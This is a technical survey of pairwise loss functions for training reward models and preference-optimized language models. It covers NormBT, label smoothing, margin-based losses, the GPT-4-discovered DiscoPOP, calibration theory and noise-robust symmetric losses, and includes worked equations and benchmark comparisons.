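The Skywork experiment varied the factor in each update that depends on the score gap. *When Distance Distracts*, by Tong Xie and colleagues, concerns the other factor, which is how much a change in the parameters would widen the gap.

With a linear scoring head, the score is r = w · h + b, where h is the response's final hidden state and w is the head's list of weights. The score gap is then

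Δ = w · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

and the Bradley-Terry loss has the following slope with respect to w:

−(1 − σ(Δ)) (h_chosen − h_rejected)

The size of this update is the prediction error, 1 − σ(Δ), multiplied by the distance between the two hidden states.

The effect on the pair's own score gap is greater still. A small step of size η on the head widens the gap by

η (1 − σ(Δ)) ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖²

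so a pair whose hidden states are ten times as far apart gains a hundred times as much from its own update.

For the rest of the network, the argument needs an assumption. Let J be the matrix that shows how a hidden state responds to small changes in the network's parameters φ. The slope with respect to φ is

−(1 − σ(Δ)) (J_chosen − J_rejected)ᵀ w

Xie and colleagues assume that similar hidden states respond similarly, so that the difference between the two matrices is at most a constant L times the distance between the hidden states. Combining both parts of the model gives

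size of update ≤ (1 − σ(Δ)) × √(1 + L²‖w‖²) × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖

The bound proves that a pair with similar hidden states receives a small update, but not that a pair with distant ones receives a large update. The researchers therefore measured the updates within groups of pairs that had nearly the same prediction error, and found that in each group the updates grew with the distance between the hidden states.

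The distance between two responses is often small when a single detail decides which one is right. In one RewardBench pair, the correct and incorrect Go programs differ only in whether a function checks the variable j or n. Of the benchmark's four categories, Reasoning has the smallest average distance and update. The two responses in a safety pair, a refusal and a harmful answer, are usually much farther apart.

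### Normalizing the distance

The proposed remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's Bradley-Terry loss by

μ / (‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖ + ε)

where μ is a running average of the distance over recent batches and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A pair at half the average distance has a weight of 2, and one at twice the average has a weight of ½. Training treats the weight as a constant. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss merely by moving hidden states apart.

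The weight depends on the two responses but not on which one the judge chose, so it cancels out on the 70% pair and the calibrated gap stays at 0.85.

Computing the exact sensitivity of every pair would require an extra backward pass, while the distance between final hidden states is already available. The two had a correlation of 0.93 for one base model. For the other, the correlation was 0.68 at first and rose to 0.93 after some training.

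The running average was essential because the typical distance changes a lot during training. Without it, the smaller model's average RewardBench score fell to 67.8, below the 72.3 obtained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

### Margin, weight and label smoothing

Xie and colleagues compared NormBT with the plain loss and three variants on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference data with ratings. In two of the variants, the rating difference served as a target margin or as a weight. The third was label smoothing:

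−(1 − α) ln σ(Δ) − α ln σ(−Δ)

Label smoothing is equivalent to reversing each label with probability α, here 0.1. The push is 0.9 − σ(Δ), which is 0.1 less than under the Bradley-Terry loss. It reaches zero at a gap of 2.20 and narrows any larger gap. Smoothing gives even a unanimous preference a finite gap, but it reduces the gap on the 70% pair from 0.85 to 0.66. Christiano and colleagues' 10% allowance for careless answers has the opposite effect because it puts the errors into the predicted probability instead of the label.

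The base models were gemma-2b-it and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for the plain loss and each variant, a step that the Skywork paper doesn't mention.

| Loss | Gemma, average | Gemma, Reasoning | Llama, average | Llama, Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 72.25 | 75.41 | 75.24 | 71.70 |
| Target margin | 71.23 | 72.98 | 74.15 | 69.97 |
| Weight | 72.53 | 78.09 | 74.84 | 72.81 |
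| Label smoothing | 69.95 | 72.28 | 74.39 | 72.52 |
| NormBT | 73.57 | 80.71 | 76.96 | 76.93 |

The reported Llama average for plain Bradley-Terry, 75.24, seems to be an error, because the paper's four category scores for that model average 74.70. With the lower figure, the weighted loss would score slightly higher than the plain one on both base models, and NormBT's lead would grow from 1.7 to 2.3 points.

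The target margin did worse than the plain loss on both models, whereas Meta reported small gains from it for Llama 2. Weighting added at most 0.3 points, compared with 1.2 in the HelpSteer2-Preference experiment. The quality of the grades may explain the difference. Nvidia had filtered out pairs with inconsistent grades, while Unified-Feedback combines ratings from many sources. Xie and colleagues also suspect overfitting to noisy ratings.

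Label smoothing lowered the Gemma model's Reasoning score by 3.1 points. The researchers' explanation is that updates on pairs with similar responses are already small, and smoothing weakens them further. This fits another result: adding the distance normalization to label smoothing raised the Gemma average from 69.95 to 73.46, the largest gain for any variant. But smoothing slightly raised the Llama model's Reasoning score, so the explanation doesn't cover every case.

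The researchers also trained both base models on the cleaned Skywork pairs. NormBT raised the Gemma average from 78.63 to 80.12 and the Llama average from 80.31 to 81.48. Llama's Reasoning score rose by 7.6 points, but its Chat score fell by 2.2 and its Safety score by 1.1, as expected from a method that gives less weight to pairs with very different responses.

Across five runs with different random seeds, each on 40,000 pairs, NormBT gave an average improvement of 1.46 points, with a standard error of 0.61. Almost all of the improvement came from Reasoning. The gain from NormBT is therefore probably real, but the 0.3-point gain from weighting is well within the noise.

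### Harder benchmarks and best-of-n selection

NormBT again scored higher than the plain loss on three harder benchmarks. It gained 1.1 points on RM-Bench (from 57.87 to 58.98), 0.5 on Preference Proxy Evaluations (from 50.82 to 51.33) and 4.1 on RewardBench 2 (from 30.08 to 34.17), where all six categories improved. Neither RewardBench 2 score is far above guessing, so that comparison shows little about how the loss would affect a strong reward model.

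The researchers also used the Gemma reward models for best-of-n selection on 1,000 prompts, with n from 1 to 402. A 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the selected responses. Responses selected with NormBT scored higher than those selected with the plain loss or any of the three variants. The larger model was also trained on Unified-Feedback, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors.

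Xie and colleagues did not train a language model with these rewards, which they list as a limitation. They also used stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimizer than the AdamW used in the Skywork experiment. AdamW rescales the update to each parameter, but only after adding up the gradients from the pairs in a batch, so distant pairs should dominate there too. The size of the gain might differ.

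NormBT gives extra weight to pairs whose responses have similar hidden states. The responses may be similar because one contains a subtle mistake, or because they are near-duplicates and the judge's choice was arbitrary, which makes normalization risky with poor data. The experiments excluded pairs with identical ratings, so their data contained fewer arbitrary choices than a raw dataset would.

### Letting GPT-4 search for a loss

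People designed all the losses above. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 propose new ones. They gave it the code and results of several known losses and asked for another. After checking that the code ran, they trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with the new loss, scored its answers on MT-Bench and gave GPT-4 the result before asking for the next loss. They tried about 100 losses this way.

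The method trains the language model directly, so Δ here is the gap between DPO's implied scores. Every run kept the researchers' DPO settings, including β = 0.05. This makes the runs comparable but may favour losses that resemble DPO's.

The search produced mostly blends and reweightings of known losses. DBAQL, which scored best on MT-Bench, mixes the logistic and exponential losses in proportions that depend on how much the score gaps vary. AQFL mixes the logistic and hinge losses. PADLL is a logistic loss that gives misranked pairs half the weight of correctly ranked ones, roughly the reverse of focal loss. The researchers chose a fourth loss, named DiscoPOP, as their main result because it did well on several tasks and has an unusual shape.

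The table compares these losses with DPO and with the hinge loss on implied scores. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are corrected for length and are against either GPT-4 or the model before preference training. The win rates for summaries are against the human-preferred text in the dataset.

| Loss | MT-Bench | Win rate against GPT-4 | Win rate against starting model | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
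| DPO, the researchers' run | 7.89 | 12.8% | 63.3% | 88.3% |
| DPO, model published earlier | 7.81 | 14.7% | 59.9% | – |
| Hinge | 7.88 | 13.2% | 59.7% | 83.0% |
| DBAQL | 7.98 | 11.4% | 54.4% | 84.7% |
| PADLL | 7.94 | 14.9% | 64.1% | 88.5% |
| AQFL | 7.93 | 15.6% | 64.4% | 85.0% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.92 | 14.8% | 65.2% | 87.6% |

DBAQL, the loss that scored highest on MT-Bench, beat DPO by 0.09 points out of 10, but two models trained with the same DPO loss differed by 0.08. With about 100 candidate losses, some would come out ahead by chance. DBAQL did worse than DPO on every other test in the table.

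DiscoPOP held up better. It raised the uncorrected win rate against GPT-4 from 11.2% to 13.2%, but each figure has a standard error of about one point. After the length correction, it was level with the previously published DPO model. Its clearest lead over DPO was in win rate against the starting model, at 65.2% to 63.3%, with standard errors of about 0.3 points. DPO was slightly ahead on summaries.

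The hinge loss was five points behind DPO on summaries, although the two had tied on that task in the LiPO experiment. The target margin of 1 may explain part of the difference. With β = 0.05, reaching that margin requires the odds between the two responses to change by a factor of e²⁰, or about 500 million. Most pairs probably never reached it, so the loss would have pushed them with constant strength, even those the model already ranked correctly.

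### The shape of DiscoPOP

DiscoPOP blends the logistic and exponential losses according to the score gap:

(1 − σ(Δ/τ)) ln(1 + e^(−Δ)) + σ(Δ/τ) e^(−Δ)

with τ = 0.05. When the gap is clearly negative, the loss is almost purely logistic, which keeps the push on badly misranked pairs below 1. When the gap is clearly positive, it is almost purely exponential.

The exponential loss is higher than the logistic loss at every gap, so switching from one to the other creates a bump. The blended loss rises from 0.79 at a gap of −0.12 to 0.85 at zero and 0.88 at 0.07, before falling. Every gap is zero at the start of training, and the slope there moves a pair towards −0.12, making the rejected response relatively more likely.

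Training usually succeeds anyway, probably because the pairs share parameters and random variation between batches carries many of them past the bump. Lu and colleagues suggest that the unusual shape may even help by adding randomness or by changing the order in which the model learns.

The bump is harder to get past when β is smaller. A gap of 0.07 requires the odds to shift towards the chosen response by a factor of 4 with β = 0.05, and by a factor of about 1,100 with β = 0.01. When the researchers trained a small model to write positive film reviews with β = 0.01, it got stuck writing mostly negative ones, and they suspect that the loss was caught in the dip on the left. With β at 2.5 or above, training collapsed after a sudden spike in the loss. DPO's logistic loss has no such bump, so it is a safer choice for trying different values of β.

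### Implied scores, regression and extra terms

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) later compared three reward models on the cleaned Skywork pairs. The first had a scoring head and used the Bradley-Terry loss. The second applied the same logistic loss to DPO-style implied scores. The third kept the scoring head and added two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs.

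| Base model | Scoring head | Scoring head, extra terms | Implied score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 83.9% | 84.2% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 90.3% | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 93.2% | 93.6% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 82.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 92.6% | 92.5% | 84.4% |

The scoring head's advantage grew from about 6 points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest. Razin and colleagues also found a clear advantage for scoring heads on new pairs from the training dataset, but Lin and colleagues found none. Both columns use the same loss function, so the difference comes from how the model computes its score, though part of it may also come from the training setup. Nikulkov found DPO training unstable in TRL, the library he used for the other models, so he trained the implied-score models with a different one.

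The two extra terms make the scores of unfinished responses meaningful. If rₖ is the score after k tokens and r is the final score, the terms are penalties on (rₖ − r)² and (rₖ − rₖ₊₁)². The first trains each partial score to predict the final score, and the second discourages sudden jumps in score between neighbouring tokens. Training treats the later score in each term as a constant, so the final score doesn't shift to match the partial ones.

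With these terms, the 32-billion-parameter model identified the better response from only the first half of each 88.9% of the time, up from 60.1%. Its accuracy on complete responses hardly changed. The terms' weights have to be small. In tests on the Llama model, a weight of 1 on the final-score term reduced accuracy on complete responses from 92.6% to 72.8%.

This study also trained language models with the resulting rewards. After PPO, a language model judge preferred the answers from the extended loss in 33.7% of comparisons and those from plain Bradley-Terry in 34.3%. The rest were ties or depended on the order in which the answers were presented. The runs differed in more than the reward, because the one with the extended loss also used the reward model as the basis for PPO's value model, which predicts the final reward during generation. Using one frozen model for both jobs cut peak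 memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%.

Comparisons between regression and Bradley-Terry are harder to interpret. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) trained reward models from many base models and found that regression did much better than Bradley-Terry. The gap was much smaller for the stronger base models, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gemma-2-9b-it. This fits the HelpSteer2-Preference result, where the two losses performed similarly at 70 billion parameters.

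Ratings give regression more information, because a rating shows how good each response is and a preference shows only which one is better. Zhang and colleagues, who trained one network with both losses, prove that reducing the squared error on individual ratings also lowers an upper bound on the share of misordered pairs. A weaker base model may depend more on the extra information in ratings. However, the labels change along with the loss, so the experiment measures their combined effect.

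### Losses in recent reward models

Recent work still treats Bradley-Terry as the standard loss. Lambert calls it the canonical way to build a reward model, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the default objective for training on pairs. The reward models in Nemotron-Cascade and POLAR use it.

Developers who change the plain loss usually add weights. INF-ORM, a reward model from 2024, was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss multiplied by 1, 3 or 10, depending on how much better GPT-4o rated the chosen response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reused these weights for one of its baselines. The weight is 1 for a pair of two good responses, 3 for a good response against a normal one, and 10 for a good response against a bad one.

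Such steep weights give strong opinions great influence. When 70% of judges call the first response slightly better and 30% call the second much better, raising the weight for "much better" from Nvidia's 3 to 10 increases the second response's lead from 0.25 to 1.46. That is the lead it would have if 81% of judges had preferred it.

Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, combine several of these changes in one loss:

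−w (1 − p)^γ ln p, where p = σ(Δ/T)

The weight w grows with the square root of the preference's strength, T is 1.2 or 1.3, and γ is between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the base model. Training used about 40,500 human preferences. With Qwen3-8B as the base model, the reward model scored 71.1 on RM-Bench, slightly above the much larger Skywork model's 70.5.

That result doesn't show that the combined loss is better than plain Bradley-Terry, because Miao and colleagues also changed how the network combines the tokens' hidden states into a score. They used the same loss for the baselines that tested this change. Qwen3-8B scored 67.3 with an ordinary scoring head on the last token, so the 3.8-point improvement came from the architecture.

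## What the losses have in common and where they differ

Most pairwise losses apply one function f to the score gap Δ and average the result over the data. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this form to treat preference learning as binary classification. The two responses are the input, the judge's choice is the label and the score gap is the prediction, so almost any classification loss can be used as a preference loss.

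The logistic function ln(1 + e^(−Δ)) gives the Bradley-Terry loss when the scores come from a scoring head, and DPO when they are implied. The squared function gives IPO. Tang and colleagues list three classification losses that had no counterpart among methods for training language models directly on preferences: the exponential loss, the truncated quadratic max(0, 1 − Δ)² and the Savage loss 1/(1 + e^Δ)².

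Adding a weight w and a target margin m extends the form to w × f(Δ − m), which also covers Llama 2's loss, SimPO and scaled Bradley-Terry. Two methods have the same loss if they use the same score, weight, target margin and f.

### Small gaps and large gaps

Tang and colleagues require f to slope downwards at a gap of zero, so that training starts by widening the gap. DiscoPOP, the loss that GPT-4 proposed, breaks this rule. Near zero, any smooth f is approximately

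f(0) + f′(0)Δ + ½f″(0)Δ²

The middle term widens the gap and the last term holds it back. If a share p of judges prefer the first response, the average of this approximation is lowest at

Δ = (2p − 1) × |f′(0)| / f″(0)

The ratio |f′(0)|/f″(0) is 2 for the logistic and Savage losses, and 1 for the exponential loss and the squared loss with a target margin of 1. On the 70% pair, the formula gives a gap of 0.8 for the first two losses and 0.4 for the other two. The exact gaps are 0.85 for the logistic and Savage losses, 0.42 for the exponential loss and 0.40 for the squared loss. These losses therefore differ mainly in scale when judges are fairly evenly divided, but they differ much more at large gaps.

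In direct training, a developer can adjust the scale through β. If judges' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, doubling β in the logistic loss gives the same optimal policy as using the exponential loss with the original β.

Tang and colleagues trained summarization models with all six functions and a range of values for β, then judged the results with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. Every loss reached a similar best win rate at a similar distance from the starting model. The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best with β near 1, and most of the others with β near 10. The losses also differed little when PaLM 2 compared 2,000 summaries. Choosing β well mattered more than choosing f, so an experiment that gives every loss the same β may favour some of them.

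### Losses that need more than one gap

Splitting a ranking into pairs preserves the common form, but choosing the best of several responses does not. The loss for that choice is

ln(1 + Σⱼ e^(−Δⱼ))

where Δⱼ is the gap between the chosen response and response j. The sum is inside the logarithm, so the push on each pair depends on the other responses. When A is the best of the four example responses, this loss is 0.515, while the three pairwise losses add up to 0.594. The Plackett-Luce loss is a series of such terms, and InfoNCE has the same formula. ListNet and InfoNCA compare a softmax over all the responses with a set of targets. LambdaRank does add up pairwise losses, but each weight depends on positions in the whole list.

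Pointwise cross-entropy, regression on ratings and NCA use each response's own score, so adding a constant to both scores changes the loss. A triplet loss fits the common form only if every comparison for a prompt has the same anchor, in which case it is a hinge loss.

### Which named methods are equivalent

Gaikwad uses an algorithm called Opal to test whether methods are equivalent. Opal represents each method as a series of operations on the score gap: adding a difference between per-response terms, multiplying by a weight and applying a function. A method has a standard form if its weights depend only on the prompt and its function always rises or always falls. Of 33 methods, 25 reduce to 14 standard forms.

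Two methods are equivalent here if they have the same optimum and rank responses in the same order, even if their gradients differ. Ten methods are equivalent to DPO in this sense. They include SPPO, Nash-MD, INPO and DNO, which come from game theory, and cDPO and rDPO, two versions of DPO for noisy labels. SimPO and ORPO are equivalent to each other, as are IPO and its online version, IPO-MD.

Several of these verdicts are doubtful:

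- cDPO adds label smoothing to DPO, so even a unanimous preference has a finite gap, while DPO's gap has no limit.
- The case for SPPO gives its gap "after simplification" without showing the steps. It compares only the gaps and not the functions applied to them.
- SimPO uses the average log-probability per token, while ORPO, as Gaikwad writes it, uses the odds of the whole response. Suppose one response has 10 tokens with a probability of 50% each and another has 20 tokens at 60% each. SimPO scores the second higher and ORPO the first.

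The evidence that some methods differ from DPO is stronger. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, subtracts the average reward of a group of responses and divides by the group's standard deviation. After this step, two responses with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 differ by 2.0 if they are the only ones in the group, but by about 0.9 if the group also includes responses with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2. The difference depends on the other responses in the group, so no fixed function of the gap between the two scores can reproduce it.

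KTO, which learns from separate good and bad labels, also differs from DPO because it weights gains and losses differently. Scaled Bradley-Terry and LambdaRank should count as different by the same test, since their weights vary between pairs for the same prompt, but Gaikwad gives LambdaRank a standard form.

### The losses side by side

The table uses a target margin of 1 for losses that need one. The last column shows how strongly each loss pushes the model towards the wrong order when the model scores the better response 5 points higher but the label is reversed.

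| Loss | Data needed | Assumption about judges | Gap from a 70% preference | Pairs already correct | Pull from a mislabeled pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, DPO | Pairs | Choices follow the logistic curve | 0.85 | Keeps widening, more and more slowly | 0.99 |
| Exponential | Pairs | Logistic curve at twice the gap | 0.42 | Keeps widening, more and more slowly | 148 |
| Hinge | Pairs | The majority is right | 1 | Stops at the target | 1 |
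| Squared, IPO | Pairs | Probability rises in a straight line with the gap | 0.40 | Narrows gaps above the target | 12 |
| Bradley-Terry with target margin | Pairs, often graded | Grades show how large the gap should be | 1.43 | Widens past the target | 1.00 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | Graded pairs | Grades mean the same to every judge | 0.85 if all grades are equal | Keeps widening, more and more slowly | 0.99 to 2.98 |
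| Pointwise cross-entropy | Good and bad labels | Labels mean the same for every prompt | 1.69 | Keeps moving each score | 0.92 for scores of ±2.5 |
| Squared error on ratings | Ratings | Judges share one scale | 0.40 for ratings one point apart | Moves the gap to the rating difference | 6 |
| Plackett-Luce | Rankings | Repeated choice of the best remaining response | 0.85 | Keeps widening, more and more slowly | 0.99 with two responses |
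| InfoNCE | One positive, several negatives | Negatives come from a known source | 0.85 if negatives are balanced | Mostly pushes down high-scoring negatives | 0.99 with one negative |
| Triplet, fixed anchor | Anchor, positive, negative | Closeness to the anchor means quality | 1 | Stops at the target | 1 |

The hinge and squared losses don't require the Bradley-Terry model, which *Cal-DPO* (2024) describes as a possible advantage. However, like every loss based on a single score per response, they can't represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

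### Correct rankings and correct probabilities

A loss is classification-calibrated if, whenever most judges prefer one response in a pair, the average loss is lowest at a score gap that favours that response. A convex loss f is calibrated if it slopes downward at zero. When a share p of judges prefers the first response, the average loss at gap Δ is pf(Δ) + (1 − p)f(−Δ), and its slope at a gap of zero is (2p − 1)f′(0). If p is more than half, this slope is negative, so the minimum is at a positive gap. The logistic, exponential, hinge and squared losses are all convex and slope downward at zero, so they are all calibrated.

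*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this result from one pair to a whole ranking. If the majority always prefers the response with the higher true score and the data cover every pair, minimizing a classification-calibrated loss over all possible scoring functions should rank every response correctly.

The proof applies the one-pair result to all pairs at once, which works only if scores can produce the best gap on every pair. Scores can do this if judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and the loss is logistic. A pair model doesn't need this condition because it predicts each pair separately.

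Even when a model can assign any scores, minimizing these losses doesn't always minimize ranking error. In the earlier example, where 60% of judges rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, scores in the order A, B, C would agree with the majority on every pair. But minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss puts B above A, and minimizing the hinge loss gives A and B equal scores, so neither reaches the lowest ranking error.

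Recovering probabilities requires more than a correct order. At a smooth minimum, the pushes from the two groups of judges balance, which gives

p = f′(−Δ) / (f′(Δ) + f′(−Δ))

The recovered preference probability is σ(Δ) for the logistic loss, σ(2Δ) for the exponential loss and ½(1 + Δ/m) for the squared loss, where Δ is the score gap and m is the target margin. The hinge loss has the same slope at Δ and −Δ when the gap is smaller than its target margin, so the formula gives 50% for every such gap and can't recover the probability.

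A developer can sometimes recover the scores without knowing how judges turn score gaps into choices. Kallus uses the constraint that the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. With sufficiently varied comparisons of at least three responses, this constraint determines the scores up to their unit and a constant for each prompt.

### Whether a loss needs a target margin

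Mohri and Zhong (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that, without a target margin, the usual losses don't guarantee neural networks a low ranking error. They prove that any bound on ranking error based only on the excess loss must allow an error of 100%. The excess loss is the difference between a model's average loss and the lowest average loss that any model in its class can reach.

The theorem assumes that the class has a model that ranks any given pair correctly and a model that gives every response the same score. It also assumes that, for any small number ε, there is a pair of different responses whose scores differ by less than ε in every model of the class.

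The proof uses a dataset that contains only this near-tied pair, with every judge preferring the second response. The model that scores both responses equally has a ranking error of 100%, because under the paper's convention a tie counts as choosing the first response. Its logistic loss is 0.693, and if ε is 0.01, no model in the class can get below 0.688. The excess loss is therefore at most 0.005, and it approaches zero as ε shrinks.

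The proof works without the tie, because the assumptions also guarantee a model that slightly favours the wrong response. But it needs the near-tied pair, and language models may not have one. If training can multiply all scores by any number, any two responses that one model scores differently have an arbitrarily large gap in score under another. Mohri and Zhong rely on this kind of scaling later in the paper. Even if scores are bounded, texts of limited length form only finitely many pairs, so none of them is near-tied once ε is small enough.

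Mohri and Zhong restore the guarantee for finite datasets with consistent labels that the model can rank correctly. Scaling up the scores then drives the loss to zero, which forces the ranking error to zero. A simple inequality shows why. A tied or misranked pair has a logistic loss of at least ln 2, so

ranking error ≤ average loss / 0.693

An average loss of 0.1 means that at most 14% of pairs are in the wrong order. With 1,000 pairs, an average below 0.00069 means that no pairs are. These bounds contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that minimizing the loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. The theorem supports only the weaker claim that getting close to the best achievable loss doesn't guarantee a low ranking error if that best loss is high.

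### The bound with a margin

For a loss f(Δ − γ) with a target margin of γ, the corresponding inequality is

ranking error ≤ average of f(Δ − γ) / f(−γ)

Mohri and Zhong's full theorem compares the model with the best in its class. Apart from corrections for the limits of the class, it reads

excess ranking error ≤ excess loss / f(−γ) + approximation gap

The approximation gap is large when even the best model can't reach the margin or when judges disagree. The bound also holds when γ is zero, so a guarantee of this kind doesn't require a margin. The paper states the zero-margin version for the exponential loss, where a target margin only multiplies the loss by a constant.

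The margin doesn't help with the near-tied pair. With ε = 0.01 and the logistic loss, the approximation gap is 0.993 without a margin and 0.994 with a margin of 1. Both bounds allow an error of 100%. On the 70% pair, a margin of 1 lowers the best possible bound from 88% to 84%, while the actual ranking error is 30%.

### Ordering losses by their tails

Mohri and Zhong also compare losses for models whose score gaps can't exceed a limit K. Their measure is

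f(K − γ) / f(−γ)

This is the bound on ranking error for a model that ranks every pair correctly with the largest gap it can produce. A lower value gives a tighter bound. For the family max(0, 1 − Δ)^k, the bound equals (1 − K/(1 + γ))^k when γ > K.

With K = 1 and γ = 3, the bound is 75% for the hinge loss (k = 1), 70% for the logistic loss, 56% for the squared hinge (k = 2) and 42% for the cubic hinge (k = 3). Mohri and Zhong conclude that losses with heavier tails, which rise faster on badly misranked pairs, give better guarantees when a model's capacity is limited. They rank the cubic hinge first, then the squared losses, including IPO, and then DPO's logistic loss.

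These bounds are loose because the model makes no ranking errors. Removing the margin tightens them to zero for all three hinge losses and to 45% for the logistic loss. The paper says the measure falls to zero for the hinge family as γ grows, but under its formula the measure rises to one, the same limit the paper criticizes in bounded losses.

Losses that grow faster as the gap becomes more negative also give mislabeled pairs more influence. At a gap of −5, the gradient magnitude is 12 for the squared hinge and 108 for the cubic hinge, compared with 0.99 for the logistic loss.

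Mohri and Zhong tested the ordering on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a margin of 1 and few trainable parameters. After 550 steps, ranking accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for the cubic hinge. These accuracies were probably measured on the training pairs. Wang and colleagues' reward models tended to disagree with about a quarter of this dataset's labels, so 99.7% accuracy suggests that the model memorized labeling errors.

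### Structure-aware DPO

Structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) sets a larger target margin for responses that differ more in meaning:

−ln σ(Δ − τd)

Here d is one minus the cosine similarity of the two responses' embeddings, and τ sets the size of the margin. This margin is meant to avoid forcing a large gap between two answers that mean the same thing. *AMaPO* lists an earlier method, ODPO, that sets a separate margin for each pair using the difference between an external reward model's scores. In contrast to SA-DPO, APLOT favours larger margins for similar responses.

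When d is zero, the formula is the DPO loss. SA-DPO therefore pushes the scores of near-synonyms apart less than a constant margin such as SimPO's does, but never less than DPO does. The score gap also depends on how different the responses are. With the average margin of 0.7 that Mohri and Zhong used in their main tests, the 70% pair settles at a gap of 1.22, but the gap stays at 0.85 if the two responses are synonyms.

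In their first experiment, Mohri and Zhong fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 100 artificial pairs of nearly identical responses. DPO ended with a loss of 0.170 and an average gap of about 1.7, while SA-DPO ended with a loss of 0.003 and a gap of about 6.3. They say DPO's loss was higher because it is trained to satisfy a margin, but DPO has no target margin. SA-DPO also separated the nearly identical responses much further than DPO did, which is the opposite of its purpose.

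The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Argilla's DPO-Mix-7k dataset. The table shows average accuracy on test pairs over five runs. The researchers divided the pairs at the median distance between responses.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, less similar half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
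| UltraFeedback, more similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most similar 20% | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, less similar half | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, more similar half | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

On each half, SA-DPO gained about two points over DPO and one over SimPO. The 11-point gain on the most similar pairs is surprising, because SA-DPO's loss is closest to DPO's there. It also implies that SA-DPO did worse than DPO on the other pairs in the more similar half. If the most similar pairs are a fifth of the whole test set, they make up two fifths of that half, and the rest of it must average about 80% for DPO and 76% for SA-DPO.

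On 200 conversational prompts, an automatic judge preferred SA-DPO's answers to DPO's 58.5% of the time, plus or minus about seven percentage points. The experiments don't include DPO with a constant margin of 0.7, which would show whether adapting the margin to each pair helps. SimPO can't replace that comparison because it also computes the score differently.

### Losses for noisy labels

An alternative to label smoothing is a corrected loss, which tries to subtract the effect of wrong labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the formula behind rDPO:

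((1 − ε)f(Δ) − εf(−Δ)) / (1 − 2ε)

Here ε is the share of reversed labels, which the developer must know or guess. The guide says ε is between 5% and 20% in most real datasets. At 50%, the denominator is zero because the labels contain no information.

A symmetric loss needs no estimate of the error rate. Its values at Δ and −Δ always add up to the same constant K, so reversing a share ε of the labels changes the average loss to

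(1 − ε)f(Δ) + εf(−Δ) = (1 − 2ε)f(Δ) + εK

Label errors shrink a symmetric loss and add a constant, but they don't move its minimum. Examples of symmetric losses are the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^Δ), and the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at Δ = −1 to 0 at Δ = 1 and is flat elsewhere. However, a symmetric loss has the same slope at Δ and −Δ, so it can't recover preference probabilities.

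Generalized cross-entropy, which Mohri and Zhong discuss as a bounded loss, is the tempered log loss from the Skywork experiment with q in place of 1 − t:

(1 − σ(Δ)^q) / q

Generalized cross-entropy approaches the Bradley-Terry loss as q approaches 0 and equals the sigmoid loss at q = 1. On the 70% pair, it is minimized at a score gap of 0.85/(1 − q), so raising q protects more against wrong labels but also exaggerates the preference more. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes on the score gap at three values of that gap, with ε = 10% for smoothing and correction.

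| Loss | Gap from a 70% preference | Push at −5 | Push at −0.5 | Push at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Label smoothing | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.52 | −0.02 |
| Corrected loss | 1.10 | 1.12 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.5 | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Sigmoid | no limit | 0.007 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

The corrected loss has a larger gradient than Bradley-Terry on every pair, including mislabeled ones, and relies on correct labels for the same or similar pairs to cancel the errors. If each pair has only one label and the network can memorize it, the gradient's magnitude never falls below 0.125 and the score gap grows without limit. The sigmoid loss, like the tempered log loss, has almost no gradient on a badly misranked pair, whether the label or the model is wrong.

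Nishimori and colleagues first compared losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was usually preferred. They trained a small network for 100 passes over 10,000 pairs. With 30% of the labels reversed, test accuracy was 82.2% for the ramp loss, 80.9% for the sigmoid loss, 66.5% for the hinge loss and 66.2% for the logistic loss. The ramp and sigmoid losses are symmetric, but symmetry alone wasn't enough for good results. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − Δ, is also symmetric, yet it reached only 77.7% with no added errors, compared with 89.8% for the logistic loss.

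With unlimited data, a model trained with the logistic loss would also learn the right order for each pair, because reversing fewer than half of the labels doesn't change the majority. The model probably did poorly because it memorized wrong labels over 100 training passes.

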